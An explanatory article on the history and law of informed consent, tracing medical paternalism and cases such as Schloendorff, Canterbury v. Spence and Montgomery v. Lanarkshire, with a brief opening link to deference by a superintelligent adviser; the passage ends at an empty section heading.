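# Informed consent and deference to people who know less than their advisers

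## What informed consent is and what it replaced

Informed consent is permission that a person able to decide gives voluntarily, after hearing what matters to the decision. A doctor may not operate on a competent adult without it, even if the doctor is certain that the operation would save the patient's life. Accepting the patient's refusal in such a case is a form of deference, which means letting another person's decision stand despite believing that one knows better. Doctors and judges mostly adopted this rule during the twentieth century, and philosophers still dispute what justifies it. The dispute now extends beyond medicine because a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in knowledge and reasoning across nearly all fields, would surpass the people it advised by much more than any doctor surpasses a patient.

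Plato thought that authority should go with knowledge. In the *Republic* he compares politics to medicine: the sick must go to a physician, and those who want to be governed must go to someone able to govern. Most people today reject this view of both politics and medicine. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out that a central defence of democracy against Plato does not support letting patients decide. That defence rests on the Condorcet jury theorem. If voters judge independently, and each is somewhat more likely to be right than wrong, a majority of them is more reliable than any one of them, and larger groups are more reliable still. If eleven people are each right 60 percent of the time, their majority will be right about 75 percent of the time.

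In a hospital, any crowd consists of doctors, so the theorem favours their judgment, at least on questions they tend to get right and where they have not all learned the same mistake. Yet a single patient with no medical expertise can refuse a treatment that every specialist in the hospital recommends.

### The parts of informed consent

A patient consents to a particular act by a particular person, under some description of the act. A man who lets a physician touch his testicles to check for cancer has agreed only to that examination. Informed consent requires the doctor to tell him the relevant facts, usually the nature of the procedure, its main risks and benefits, and the alternatives. He must also understand what he is told, which he may not if the doctor explains it in obscure Latin terms. Finally, his agreement must be voluntary, which rules out consent that a doctor gets by lying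 or that relatives extract by threats.

The remaining condition is capacity, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a decision. The law requires it before a person's choice binds others. A patient who meets this minimum may make a choice that everyone else thinks foolish, as when a Jehovah's Witness refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds. If a patient lacks capacity, doctors turn to the patient's earlier written instructions or to a proxy who decides on the patient's behalf.

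Agreement has to meet all these conditions, but refusal does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a patient who refuses a safe and urgent operation because of a simple misunderstanding of the medical facts, with no time left to correct it. Although the refusal is uninformed, medical practice forbids doctors to strap the patient down and operate.

"The patient decides" can mean different things. The patient may receive information, such as a diagnosis or a list of risks; may hold a veto, the power to stop a treatment by refusing it; or may have a choice among several treatments that the doctor is willing to give. A patient can have some of these without the others. A doctor who announces the diagnosis and proceeds regardless has given the patient information but no veto. A surgeon who explains one operation thoroughly and never mentions the alternative leaves the patient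 with a veto and some information, but no choice among treatments.

A 1958 Minnesota case, *Bang v. Charles T. Miller Hospital*, shows why the choice matters. A man with urinary trouble agreed to a prostate operation. Nobody told him that the surgeon would also tie off his sperm ducts, which would leave him sterile. Leaving the ducts alone carried a risk of serious infection. The state's supreme court held that, because there was no emergency, he should have been told about both options and allowed to choose. The judges in *Natanson v. Kline* (1960) later quoted this part of the ruling. The right to choose does not entitle patients to whatever they want; someone who needs a liver, for example, cannot move up the waiting list by insisting.

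### Medicine before informed consent

For most of the history of Western medicine, doctors recognised few of these duties, and many thought silence was a kindness. An often-quoted Hippocratic passage tells the physician to "conceal most things from the patient" and to give orders cheerfully. A character in Plato's *Laws* mocks the doctor who stops to explain, saying that the sick man "does not want to be made a doctor, but to get well".

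Medical paternalism is the view that doctors may withhold information from patients, or override their choices, for their own good. The surgeon Steven Raper gives examples in *Martin Salgo and the Dawn of Patient Autonomy* (2025). The medieval surgeon Henri de Mondeville expected patients to obey without question. Benjamin Rush, an eighteenth-century American physician, wanted obedience to be "prompt, strict, and universal", though he also wanted patients to learn enough medicine to see why they should comply. The American Medical Association's first code of ethics, in 1847, allowed doctors to lie if they thought the lie served the patient.

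Surveys show that many American doctors were still withholding cancer diagnoses from their patients around 1960. Aljubran (2010) collects the figures in *The attitude towards disclosure of bad news to cancer patients in Saudi Arabia*. Of 442 Philadelphia physicians who answered a questionnaire in 1953, 31 percent said they always told patients the details of the diagnosis. In a 1960 survey of 5,000 physicians, the share was 16 percent. In the best-known study, published by Donald Oken in 1961, 90 percent of 219 Chicago physicians said they generally did not tell patients that they had cancer. The questions differed, and a doctor who usually told patients would not be counted among those who always did, but all three surveys suggest that withholding was common.

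The public was less inclined to secrecy than doctors were. In polls for the American Cancer Society in 1948, 1955 and 1962, between 60 and 64 percent of adults gave a clear yes when asked whether a person with cancer should be told. A large minority did not, but the steady majority makes it hard to accept Aljubran's reading of the polls, that the public felt much as doctors did.

Doctors later changed their minds about telling patients they had cancer. *Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient* (Novack, Plumer and colleagues, 1979) reports a 1977 survey that sent Oken's questionnaire to 699 medical staff at a university hospital. Of the 264 who replied, 97 percent preferred to tell. Those who believed in telling may have been more likely to reply, but even if all the others had favoured silence, about 37 percent of the whole group would have preferred telling, against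 roughly 10 percent of Oken's sample. Teaching hospitals may have moved faster than the rest of the profession, and stated preferences don't show what doctors actually did, but sampling alone is unlikely to explain a shift of that size.

The reason for the change is less clear. Both generations of doctors named clinical experience as the main basis for their policy, but they drew opposite conclusions from it. Novack and colleagues concluded that physicians were still acting on "emotion-laden personal conviction" rather than research. Treatment had also improved. When most people saw cancer as a death sentence, a diagnosis gave the patient little to decide. Once surgery, radiation and drugs offered real alternatives, patients needed to know their diagnosis to choose among them.

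### Battery and the right to refuse

American courts protected a patient's right to refuse treatment well before they protected the right to be informed about it. In 1905 the Supreme Court of Minnesota ruled against a surgeon who had permission to operate on a woman's right ear but operated on the left instead, after finding it in worse condition once she was under anaesthetic. The most famous statement of the principle came in the New York Court of Appeals' decision in *Schloendorff v Society of N.Y. Hosp* (1914).

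Mary Schloendorff entered the New York Hospital in January 1908 with a stomach complaint. Doctors found a lump and told her they could not identify it without examining her under ether. By her account, she agreed to the examination but said there must be no operation. While she was unconscious, a surgeon removed a tumour. Gangrene developed in her left arm, and she lost some of her fingers. The doctors disputed her account, but the trial judge had taken the case away from the jury, so the appeal judges had to assume it was true. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that every adult of sound mind may decide "what shall be done with his own body". He added that a surgeon who operates without consent commits an assault, unless the patient is unconscious and the operation cannot wait.

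Schloendorff still lost her case because she had sued the hospital. The court held that a charitable hospital was not liable for the acts of its physicians, whom it regarded as independent professionals.

Cardozo called the wrong a trespass, not merely negligence. Lawyers today would call it battery, the touching of a person without permission. A patient who sues for battery need not show that the surgeon was careless, and even a flawless operation is battery if the patient forbade it. To prove negligence, the patient has to show that the doctor owed a duty of care, fell short of it, and caused harm as a result. Battery fits badly where the patient agreed, knowing roughly what the doctor would do, but learned of the dangers only when one of them occurred. Courts turned to negligence for these cases, which raised the question of how much a careful doctor would have told the patient.

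### Negligence and the professional standard

The phrase "informed consent" entered American case law in 1957 through a lawsuit brought by Martin Salgo, a 55-year-old shipping clerk with poor circulation in his legs. He had gone to Stanford's hospital for an aortography. In this procedure, doctors put a long needle through the back into the main artery, inject a fluid that shows up on X-rays, and photograph the blood vessels. The morning after the procedure, he could not move his legs, and he never recovered their use. His doctors admitted they had not explained the possible dangers. A jury awarded him $250,000, which the trial judge reduced to $213,355.

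In *Salgo v. Leland Stanford etc. Bd. Trustees*, the appeal court reversed the judgment because of a faulty jury instruction on a separate point. To guide any retrial, Judge Absalom Bray also discussed what doctors must disclose. He wrote that a physician who withholds facts necessary for "an intelligent consent" violates a duty to the patient. But he added that a full list of remote risks might frighten an anxious patient out of a fairly safe operation, so the physician must have some discretion, consistent with "the full disclosure of facts necessary to an informed consent". He did not explain how a doctor could both exercise discretion and make full disclosure. Raper traces the phrase "informed consent" to a brief that the American College of Surgeons had filed in support of Salgo's surgeon.

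Three years later, in *Natanson v. Kline*, the Supreme Court of Kansas tried to settle who decides how much a doctor must tell a patient. The patient had sued over injuries that followed cobalt radiation treatment, which she received after a cancerous breast was removed. On the evidence before the court, her doctor had told her nothing about the dangers. The court started from "the premise of thorough-going self determination", under which a person of sound mind may refuse even lifesaving surgery and a doctor may not use deception to get around the refusal. But it required a doctor to disclose only what "a reasonable medical practitioner" would disclose in the same or a similar situation. Complete silence failed even this standard, so the court ordered a new trial. The judges added that a doctor probably had a privilege to withhold a cancer diagnosis from an unstable or severely depressed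 patient whose recovery the news would endanger.

This is the professional standard, the rule that doctors must disclose what responsible doctors customarily disclose. It fits poorly with the premise it is supposed to serve. In 1961, a Chicago doctor who hid a cancer diagnosis was doing what nine in ten doctors in Oken's sample did. By 1977 the custom seemed to have reversed, though the truth was as useful to patients in 1961 as it was then. The court in *Natanson* said that disclosure had to be enough for informed consent, but it left open what would follow if the customary amount fell short.

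Custom was also hard for a patient to prove. A member of the profession had to testify to it, and Bray wrote of a "conspiracy of silence" that made it almost impossible to find doctors who would testify against a colleague.

English law gave doctors even more discretion. John Bolam, a car salesman with severe depression, signed a consent form in 1954 for electroconvulsive therapy, in which doctors pass a current through the brain to cause a seizure. The staff gave him no muscle relaxant and did not hold him down, and the convulsions drove the heads of both thigh bones through his pelvis. Nobody had warned him of the risk of fractures. *A responsible body of medical men* (2021), an article from the doctors' defence organisation MDDUS, reports that the same hospital had already seen six.

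The patient had signed, so permission was not the issue. One of the hospital's expert witnesses said he would not have mentioned the risk unless the patient asked, because he did not want to give a mentally ill man the opportunity to refuse the only treatment likely to help.

At the trial in 1957 the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows "a practice accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical men", even where other doctors disagree. The jury found for the hospital. Under this rule, the Bolam test, a doctor who had not disclosed a risk needed to show only that a responsible group of colleagues would also have stayed silent, even if most would not have. Doctors could answer complaints about undisclosed risks this way until the UK Supreme Court rejected the test for that purpose in *Montgomery v. Lanarkshire* (2015). The English judge Henry Brooke, who had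 worked on such cases as a barrister, observed that the profession "in effect set the standards". His published lecture *Patients, Doctors and the Law (1963-2003)* (2015) contrasts this with the treatment of solicitors, whose proper practice judges felt qualified to decide themselves. In the late 1970s Brooke wrote five hundred pages on medicine for a standard legal encyclopedia, and he doubted that he had mentioned patients' rights at all.

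### The loss of trust in professional discretion

A rule that leaves disclosure to doctors assumes that they will use their discretion for the patient's benefit. Research on human subjects gave the public strong reasons to doubt that assumption. An American military tribunal at Nuremberg tried Nazi physicians for experiments on concentration camp prisoners, and its 1947 judgment set out ten principles for research, now called the Nuremberg Code. The first makes the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential", and another leaves subjects free to end the experiment. Raper notes that Germany already had official guidelines on human experimentation, which the physicians had ignored.

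The Code covered experiments but not ordinary treatment, and lawyers soon argued in court about the difference. Salgo's lawyers claimed that his doctors had experimented on him by injecting 50 cubic centimetres of a fluid, when 10 to 15 was adequate according to the manufacturer's leaflet. The appeal court disagreed because other doctors customarily used such doses.

In July 1972, newspapers reported that the US Public Health Service had observed some 400 Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, for forty years without telling them what they had or treating them for it, even after penicillin became the standard cure. The news made it harder for American doctors to think of Nuremberg as relevant only to a criminal regime. Two months before the reports, in *Canterbury v. Spence*, a federal appeals court in Washington had ruled that the medical profession's customs do not determine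 what doctors must tell patients.

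## How Canterbury v. Spence made the patient's needs the test of disclosure

In December 1958 Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old clerk-typist at the FBI, developed severe pain between his shoulder blades. Drugs from two general practitioners did not help, so he went to William Spence, a neurosurgeon. An X-ray showed nothing wrong, but an injection of dye into the spinal column revealed a defect in the upper back. Spence suspected a ruptured disc and told Canterbury he would need a laminectomy, which removes the back part of a vertebra. According to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), he did not object or ask what the operation involved.

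His mother, a widow with little money, lived in West Virginia and used a neighbour's telephone. She asked Spence whether the operation was serious. He replied "not anymore than any other operation" and told her she did not need to come to Washington. She came anyway, but the operation was over by the time she reached the hospital on 11 February 1959, and she signed a consent form there.

The next day Canterbury fell from his bed while trying to urinate. By his account, nobody was helping him and the bed had no side rail. Within hours he could not move his legs. A second operation restored some muscle control, but at the trial nine years later he still walked on crutches and was incontinent.

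Spence testified that paralysis could follow about 1 percent of laminectomies, even without a fall. He called this "a very slight possibility" and thought it bad practice to tell patients about it, because they might refuse surgery they needed, and fear might worsen the result for those who went ahead.

Nobody established what had paralysed Canterbury. Spence blamed the swollen spinal cord he had found during the operation, though he had earlier written that tight stitches might be responsible. The fall was another possible cause. The trial judge ruled for Spence and the hospital without letting the jury decide. He said Canterbury had produced no medical evidence that Spence was negligent, and no medical testimony that poor care by the hospital had caused the paralysis. In May 1972 the appeal court reversed that ruling and ordered a new trial.

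Canterbury sued about two years after turning 21, when the time limits began to run. That was too late for a battery claim, which had a one-year limit, but not for a negligence claim, which had a three-year limit. His complaint about Spence's silence therefore depended on what a careful doctor was obliged to tell him.

### The duty to explain

Judge Spottswood Robinson, who wrote the opinion, started from Cardozo's statement in *Schloendorff* that adults of sound mind have the right to decide what happens to their own bodies. He added that a person truly consents only by making an informed choice, which requires a chance to weigh the options and their risks. Most patients know little medicine and have only their doctor to ask. Robinson called their dependence on the doctor for information "well-nigh abject" and concluded that the doctor has a duty to inform them.

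Plato thought the sick should submit to physicians because physicians know more. Robinson did not dispute that they know more, and observed that even a nurse or a general practitioner may know far less than the specialist treating them. But he treated the patient's ignorance as a reason for the doctor to explain, never as a reason to decide for the patient. The answer may seem obvious to a trained doctor, he wrote, but it is for patients to determine where their own interests lie.

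The doctor must also disclose without waiting to be asked. A patient may be "ignorant, confused, overawed by the physician or frightened by the hospital", and few patients would know what to ask until someone had explained the basics. Canterbury, who asked nothing, fits this description well.

The argument works only if an explanation can give patients what they need to choose. Some lawyers doubted that doctors could explain risks clearly or that patients could follow the explanations. The D.C. Circuit answered that a doctor had to describe in plain language the available treatments, their goals, and the risks of having them or of having no treatment, but did not have to provide "a short medical education". The court thought that only an exceptional patient would fail to understand this "at least in a rough way", though it cited no studies of patients' understanding. It also required only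 a reasonable effort to explain, so a doctor who explains properly has complied even if the patient does not fully understand.

### Why professional custom could not set the standard

Most American courts that recognised a duty to disclose risks had tied it to what doctors customarily disclosed. Robinson gave four objections to this:

- He doubted that doctors had any real custom about which risks to mention.
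- Where there was no custom, a court might mistake the absence for a custom of silence, and medical witnesses might pass off their own opinions as professional practice.
- Patients differ so much that only the circumstances of the particular patient could justify silence, which a general practice cannot take into account.
- A rule based on custom gives doctors alone the power to decide what patients hear, although the purpose of disclosure is to let patients decide about treatment.

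The doubt about whether a custom existed was the weakest of these objections. Oken's survey of Chicago doctors suggests that they customarily didn't tell patients they had cancer, though the survey concerned diagnoses and not the risks of surgery. The objection about power doesn't depend on whether there was a custom, because even if all doctors agreed on what to disclose, they would still be setting the limits of a right that belonged to their patients.

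Robinson also argued that courts had misunderstood why doctors have a special standard of care. The law compares a surgeon with other surgeons because operating takes skills that ordinary people lack. Deciding whether to tell a patient about a danger often takes no such skill, and in those cases doctors must act reasonably in the circumstances, like everyone else. Where medical judgment is involved, professional custom is still useful evidence, but it isn't conclusive.

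### Material risks

Robinson used the patient's need for information, rather than medical custom, to determine what doctors must disclose. In principle, "all risks potentially affecting the decision must be unmasked". He rejected the "full" disclosure that some earlier courts had spoken of, because no doctor could discuss every remote danger and few patients would want that.

Ideally, he wrote, doctors would disclose whatever the particular patient would think significant. But a doctor can't read the patient's mind, and courts in negligence cases judge people by what they could reasonably have foreseen. The D.C. Circuit therefore adopted a test from *Informed Consent to Therapy*, a 1970 law review article by Waltz and Scheuneman. Under this test, known as the reasonable-patient standard, a risk is material if a reasonable person, in the patient's position as the doctor knows or should know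 it, "would be likely to attach significance to the risk or cluster of risks" when deciding about the treatment.

Some commentators thought doctors had to disclose only those risks that would have made the patient refuse treatment. Robinson replied that a cluster of two or more risks might lead a patient to refuse even if no single risk would have.

The test has no numerical threshold. Whether a danger is material depends on how likely it is and how bad it would be, so even a very small chance of death or serious disability may be material. Robinson cited earlier cases showing that probability alone does not decide the question. One court had required disclosure of a 1 percent chance of hearing loss, while another had not required disclosure of a 1.5 percent chance of losing an eye. Doctors need not mention dangers that most people know about, such as infection after surgery, or those the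 patient has already discovered. If reasonable people could disagree about whether a risk needed disclosing, the jury decides.

Jurors bring their own preferences to that decision. The LSU Law Center suggests that this favours disclosure, because a juror is more likely to add to what a patient should be told than to call another juror's worry unreasonable. King (2015), in *The Reasonable Patient and the Healer*, sees a conceptual difficulty in applying the "reasonable person" to informed consent at all. In ordinary negligence the phrase describes how careful people must be towards others, and a driver's preference for taking risks is no excuse. In informed consent it has to describe what a patient should care about when deciding about their own body, and reasonable people may differ on that.

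### Medical facts and their importance

The materiality test also changed who could give evidence. Experts still had to identify the risks of a treatment, describe what happens if a disease goes untreated, and usually say what caused an injury. But any witness with the relevant knowledge could testify that the doctor had not mentioned a risk, and a jury could decide without an expert whether the risk would matter to a patient. This helped patients who could not find a doctor willing to testify against a colleague.

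Whether a 1 percent risk of paralysis matters depends partly on how dangerous it would be not to operate, which only a doctor could tell Canterbury. But once the patient has those facts, medical training doesn't help anyone judge how much back pain is worth enduring to avoid the risk.

Choosing which alternatives to mention involves more medical judgment. *Canterbury* required doctors to discuss alternatives, but courts have since done little to develop that duty, according to *Informed Consent in the Restatement of Medical Malpractice* (Hall, 2024). Mark Hall helped to draft the Restatement, a summary of American law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. He reports that when a doctor fails to discuss a more aggressive option, such as a CT scan, even courts using the reasonable-patient standard have repeatedly refused to treat the case as one of informed consent,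 and ask instead whether the doctor practised competently.

The Restatement requires doctors to mention material alternatives, but they need only say that the alternatives exist and roughly what they are. It advises that an option the doctor reasonably considers medically unsound is generally not material, unless the patient has shown an interest in it. Doctors therefore still control much of the list from which patients choose. Most courts also do not expect surgeons to volunteer how often they have performed an operation, though surgeons must answer truthfully if a patient asks.

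### When doctors may stay silent

Robinson recognised two exceptions to the duty to disclose. The first is for emergencies, when a doctor may treat a patient who cannot consent if the harm from waiting is imminent and greater than the harm the treatment could cause. The doctor should still try to get a relative's consent if there is time.

The therapeutic exception lets a doctor withhold information when disclosing it would seriously harm the patient. Some patients might become too distressed to decide rationally, or their reaction might complicate treatment or cause psychological damage. Robinson accepted the exception but warned that without strict limits it "might devour the disclosure rule itself". He placed the burden of producing evidence for it on the doctor, and said the doctor might still need to tell a close relative.

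He then held that a doctor may not keep quiet merely because the patient might refuse a treatment the doctor thinks necessary, which was the justification doctors were most likely to offer. That attitude, he wrote, "presumes instability or perversity for even the normal patient". In *Salgo*, Judge Bray had given doctors some discretion because he worried about such refusals. Under *Canterbury*, disclosure is meant partly to make refusal possible.

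This defeated most of Spence's defence. He had testified that if he mentioned paralysis, "a tremendous percentage of people" would not have surgery, although 99 percent of patients did well. If he was right, his testimony is strong evidence that the risk was material, since knowing about it would have changed many patients' decisions. His concern about psychological reactions could have fallen within the exception, but he was speaking of patients in general and pointed to nothing that made Canterbury unusually vulnerable. That concern also did not explain why he had not told Canterbury's mother, when her son was legally still a minor.

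### What the patient would have decided

To win, a patient must prove that the doctor wrongly failed to disclose a risk, that the risk came about and caused harm, and that disclosure would probably have prevented the harm by leading the patient to refuse the treatment. Courts therefore have to determine what would have happened if the doctor had disclosed the risk.

To decide whether disclosure would have changed the patient's choice, the D.C. Circuit asked what a prudent person in the patient's position would have decided after hearing of all the significant dangers. The court declined to rely on the patient's own answer because an injured patient can only guess at it and knows by then how the treatment turned out. Relying on it would expose doctors to the patient's "hindsight and bitterness". The patient's testimony is relevant but should not dominate.

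This objective causation test is hard to reconcile with the right it is meant to protect. Robinson wrote in the same opinion that a patient may choose "for any reason that appeals to him". Suppose a woman would rather live with severe back pain than accept a 1 percent chance of paralysis, although most prudent people would take the chance. The law protects her decision if her surgeon tells her about the risk and she refuses, but if he conceals it and she is paralysed, she may get no compensation, because most prudent people would have agreed to the operation even knowing the risk.

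Robinson argued for a reasonable-person test of disclosure because a doctor has to decide in advance what to say and can't know everything a patient values. That argument does not apply to causation, because what the doctor could foresee has no bearing on what this patient would have done if told of the risk. The only reason to ask what a prudent person would have done instead is that the patient's own choice is hard to prove. But courts can often check a patient's claim against what the patient said or did at the time.

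Canterbury also lost the new trial, where his decision to have another laminectomy counted against him. An obituary in Valley News reports that he chose to have the operation between the two trials, for new back pain. His choice seemed to discredit his claim that he would have refused the first one. Alan Meisel, a health law scholar who wrote an account of the case, pointed out that the later operation carried less risk for a man who was already paralysed. Canterbury did not learn how influential his case had become until Meisel interviewed him, decades after the ruling.

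### Henderson v. Milobsky

Robinson returned to materiality and causation in the D.C. Circuit's *Henderson v. Milobsky* (1978). An oral surgeon had removed David Henderson's impacted lower right wisdom tooth. Henderson's jaw and lips were numb afterwards, and nearly two years later he still had reduced feeling in a patch about half an inch square below his lip. He said nobody had warned him this could happen, but the surgeon said he had.

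Henderson claimed that he would have declined the extraction if he had known it might cause even temporary numbness. But about two weeks after the extraction, with his face still numb, he went back to have the other lower wisdom tooth removed. The court held that no reasonable juror could believe his claim. The judges used evidence about the actual patient to decide what he would have done, which suggests that courts need not always ask what an imaginary prudent person would have decided.

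The court decided that no prudent juror could find the risk of permanent numbness material, so the question should not go to a jury. The surgeon had seen three to five cases of numbness in more than 100,000 extractions, all of them temporary. On those figures, the chance of temporary numbness was at most about 1 in 20,000, and the chance of permanent numbness was below 1 in 100,000. Losing feeling in a small part of the face is also unpleasant but hardly disabling. The court sent back only Henderson's separate claim that the surgeon had pulled the tooth carelessly.

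The D.C. Circuit added in a footnote that doctors can meet their duty by offering information. A patient may decline the offer and rely completely on the doctor, even if that is unwise. In the same footnote, the court limited the therapeutic exception to cases where disclosure would directly harm the patient's health, and repeated that fear of a foolish decision is not enough. The court described the purpose of these lawsuits as "to protect the patient's dignity and free will" and did not claim that patients who know the risks make better medical decisions.

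### The division among American states

The Supreme Court of California adopted a similar rule later in 1972, and courts in Canada, Australia, Ireland, New Zealand and Malaysia eventually did too. *Geographic Variation in Informed Consent Law* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2007) found that in 2002, 25 American states and the District of Columbia used the reasonable-patient standard, 23 states used the professional standard, and Colorado and Georgia mixed the two.

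Some legislatures had written the professional standard into statutes during the malpractice insurance crises of the 1970s and 1980s, presumably to reduce lawsuits. At least two states have changed since the 2002 count. A Texas law of 2003 arguably moved that state to the professional standard, and Wisconsin's legislature replaced its reasonable-patient rule with a reasonable-physician one. A columnist on the medical site MDedge describes the Wisconsin change and approves of it, arguing that the old rule let patients demand an exhaustive discussion of every possible diagnosis. If no other state has changed, that would leave 23 states with the patient standard and 25 with the professional one. Hall wrote in 2024 that the states divide "almost in half" with no clear trend.

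The choice of standard appears to affect who wins. Studdert and colleagues examined 714 jury verdicts in informed consent cases from 25 states between 1985 and 2002. Patients won 27 percent of cases under the reasonable-patient standard and 17 percent under the professional standard. In other malpractice cases they won 36 and 37 percent, so more generous juries probably don't explain the gap. The gap also remained after the researchers accounted for the size of the risk and the severity of the injury. But lawyers may take different cases to trial under each standard, and verdicts don't show what doctors tell the many patients who never sue.

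On that point Hall thinks the standards are converging. Medical schools now teach doctors to attend to what patients want to know, so professional opinion should increasingly require the disclosures a reasonable patient would want. He admits that this is partly a hope. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third*, whose final draft members approved in 2024, sets out both standards without endorsing either. Under either standard, doctors must answer relevant questions truthfully and provide information they know the patient reasonably wants. Hall considers this an important safeguard but concedes that patients may be reluctant to ask or may not know what to ask about, which was Robinson's reason for requiring doctors to volunteer information.

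Kohn (2024), in *Informed Consent in the New Restatement on Medical Malpractice*, objects to presenting the professional and reasonable-patient standards as equals. She argues that the professional standard conflicts with the purpose of informed consent, and she doubts that doctors have accepted that purpose as fully as the Restatement's drafters believe. Her example is letting medical trainees perform pelvic examinations on unconscious women who have not agreed to them, which many medical communities still accept. This is a serious problem for the idea that professional opinion can now stand in for the patient's, because a rule based on that opinion gives doctors little reason to mention a practice that their profession accepts, even if it would horrify many patients. Kohn also sees "a creeping move" among the states towards the reasonable-patient standard, although the changes in Texas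 and Wisconsin went the other way.

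## Montgomery v. Lanarkshire and the decisions still left to doctors

While American states divided over the two standards, British doctors could still defend not disclosing a risk under the Bolam test by showing that responsible medical opinion supported their silence. The UK Supreme Court removed that defence in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, in a judgment by Kerr and Reed (2015) with which the other five judges agreed. In 2023 the court held that professional opinion still determines which alternative treatments a doctor has to mention.

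### The risk Nadine Montgomery did not hear about

In 1999 Nadine Montgomery was expecting her first baby. She was just over five feet tall and had insulin-dependent diabetes, which tends to produce large babies with broad shoulders. For diabetic mothers, a vaginal birth carries a 9 to 10 percent risk of shoulder dystocia, an emergency in which the baby's shoulders are too wide to follow the head through the pelvis. Her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, told her that the baby was larger than usual but did not mention this risk.

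In about 70 percent of cases, staff can free the baby by forcing the mother's knees up towards her shoulders. If that fails, they may push the head back into the womb and perform an emergency caesarean, or cut through the joint at the front of the pelvis. About 11 percent of the mothers haemorrhage, and 3.8 percent suffer the most severe kind of tear. The baby has about a 0.2 percent risk of injury to the brachial plexus, the nerves that connect the arm to the spinal cord, and a less than 0.1 percent risk of cerebral palsy or death from lack of oxygen.

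Kerr and Reed first give those last two figures as rates among cases of shoulder dystocia. The risk for a diabetic woman starting labour would then be about a tenth of those figures, but later in the judgment they seem to treat the 0.2 percent as the risk of vaginal birth itself. Either way, the mother was far more likely to go through a frightening emergency than her baby was to suffer permanent harm.

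Montgomery told McLellan more than once that she feared the baby was too big to deliver vaginally. McLellan later said that she would have explained shoulder dystocia if Montgomery had asked about specific risks, and would have performed a caesarean if she had requested one. McLellan had also decided to offer a caesarean without being asked if she expected the baby to weigh more than 4 kilograms. She estimated that the baby would weigh 3.9 kilograms at 38 weeks, but she had arranged to induce labour at 38 weeks and 5 days. She accepted in court that an estimate for that date would have been over 4 kilograms.

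Labour stalled, and McLellan used forceps. The baby's shoulders stuck when half of his head was out, and she needed twelve minutes to pull him free. Pressure on the umbilical cord had deprived him of oxygen. He has cerebral palsy affecting all four limbs, and the delivery also paralysed one arm. A planned caesarean would have prevented both injuries.

### How the doctor's own evidence proved causation

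The Scottish trial judge ruled against Montgomery on both disclosure and causation. Two expert witnesses criticised McLellan's silence, but two defended it, which was enough to pass the Bolam test. The judge did not believe that Montgomery would have chosen a caesarean. He reasoned that the risk of grave injury to the baby was minimal and that McLellan would still have recommended a vaginal birth. Montgomery had also said she was "not arrogant enough to demand" an operation that nobody had offered her.

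McLellan had told the court that she did not raise shoulder dystocia with diabetic patients because, if she did, they would all ask for a caesarean, and she thought caesareans were "not in the maternal interests". She said that Montgomery, if told, "would have no doubt requested a caesarean section". Gerald Mason, one of the experts on McLellan's side, agreed that most such women would request the operation if warned.

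McLellan gave this evidence to justify her silence, but it proved her patient's case on causation. The trial judge had found her credible and reliable, yet he left it out of what he presented as all the evidence on the point. The Supreme Court therefore overturned his finding, which appeal courts seldom do. Kerr and Reed also thought he should have considered how Montgomery would have reacted to a 9 to 10 percent risk of shoulder dystocia if she had been told its possible consequences and the alternative, and nobody had pressed her to accept her doctor's recommendation. Instead, he had considered how she would have reacted to a tiny risk of catastrophe.

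Spence's reason for not mentioning the risk had also shown that it mattered to patients. But the American court asked what a prudent person would have decided, whereas the British judges asked what Nadine Montgomery herself would probably have decided. Her own doctor had testified that she would have chosen a caesarean.

### From Sidaway to the test of 2015

Montgomery lost in the Scottish courts because they followed *Sidaway* (1985), a case about a surgeon who had not warned of a risk. The judges who decided *Sidaway* in the House of Lords, then the highest British court, gave several different accounts of what doctors must disclose.

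Lord Diplock applied the Bolam test to everything a doctor does, including giving advice. He thought volunteering risks could only deter patients from treatment that an expert believed they needed. He admitted that a judge, as "a highly educated man of experience", would want to know the risks to his own body, and expected doctors to tell such a man whatever he asked. Lord Bridge also relied mainly on medical opinion, but allowed a judge to overrule it where a patient obviously needed to know about a risk to make an informed choice, such as a 10 percent risk of a stroke. He added that a doctor must answer a patient's specific questions truthfully and fully.

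Lord Scarman began with the patient's right to decide and arrived at a reasonable-patient standard close to that of *Canterbury*. He observed that doctors aim at health and the relief of pain, but patients may have other aims and values that lead them to a different decision. Kerr and Reed took up this point, noting that patients differ in how much they value a longer life against a better one, or their appearance against freedom from pain. A doctor therefore can't identify the "right" decision by clinical judgment alone.

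Lord Bridge's rule about questions was hard to reconcile with the rest of his approach. In *Rogers v. Whitaker* (1992), the High Court of Australia pointed out that if medical opinion determines what a careful doctor must disclose, a patient's question should make no difference, because it does not alter that opinion. The rule also favours patients who already know something. Those who know least cannot frame a specific question, so they express a general worry, as Montgomery did. The Scottish appeal judges held that such "general anxieties or concerns" had not obliged McLellan to explain anything.

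Whitaker was already blind in one eye. She asked anxiously about risks, but her surgeon did not warn her that she could go blind in the other eye. The Australian judges agreed that professional opinion has great weight, and is often decisive, when a court asks whether a doctor treated a patient competently. But they held that whether the patient had the information she needed to choose was "a question of a different order". They adopted a reasonable-patient standard and added a second part covering risks that the particular patient would care about.

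English judges had also been moving away from *Sidaway* without saying so. In *Pearce* (1999), the Court of Appeal said that doctors should normally disclose any significant risk that would affect a reasonable patient's judgment. The barrister Charles Foster therefore saw the 2015 ruling as confirming a change that had already happened, and in *The last word on consent?* he called it the "belated obituary" of medical paternalism. The ruling made more difference in Scotland, where Montgomery had lost twice under the old rule.

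Paragraph 87 of the judgment sets out the present law. An adult of sound mind may decide which of the available treatments to have, if any. The doctor must take reasonable care to make the patient aware of the material risks of the recommended treatment and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if either of these is true:

- A reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it.
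- The doctor knows, or should reasonably know, that this particular patient would be likely to attach significance to it.

The second limb protects patients whose worries are unusual but known to the doctor. As in *Canterbury*, whether a risk is material depends not only on its probability but also on how much the patient wants the benefits and what the alternatives are. The doctor must explain the risks, benefits and alternatives in terms the patient can understand, and does not meet this duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" or collecting a signature. Patients may decline to discuss the risks, and the court kept the therapeutic exception with much the same limits as in *Canterbury*.

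### Assessing risks and discussing them

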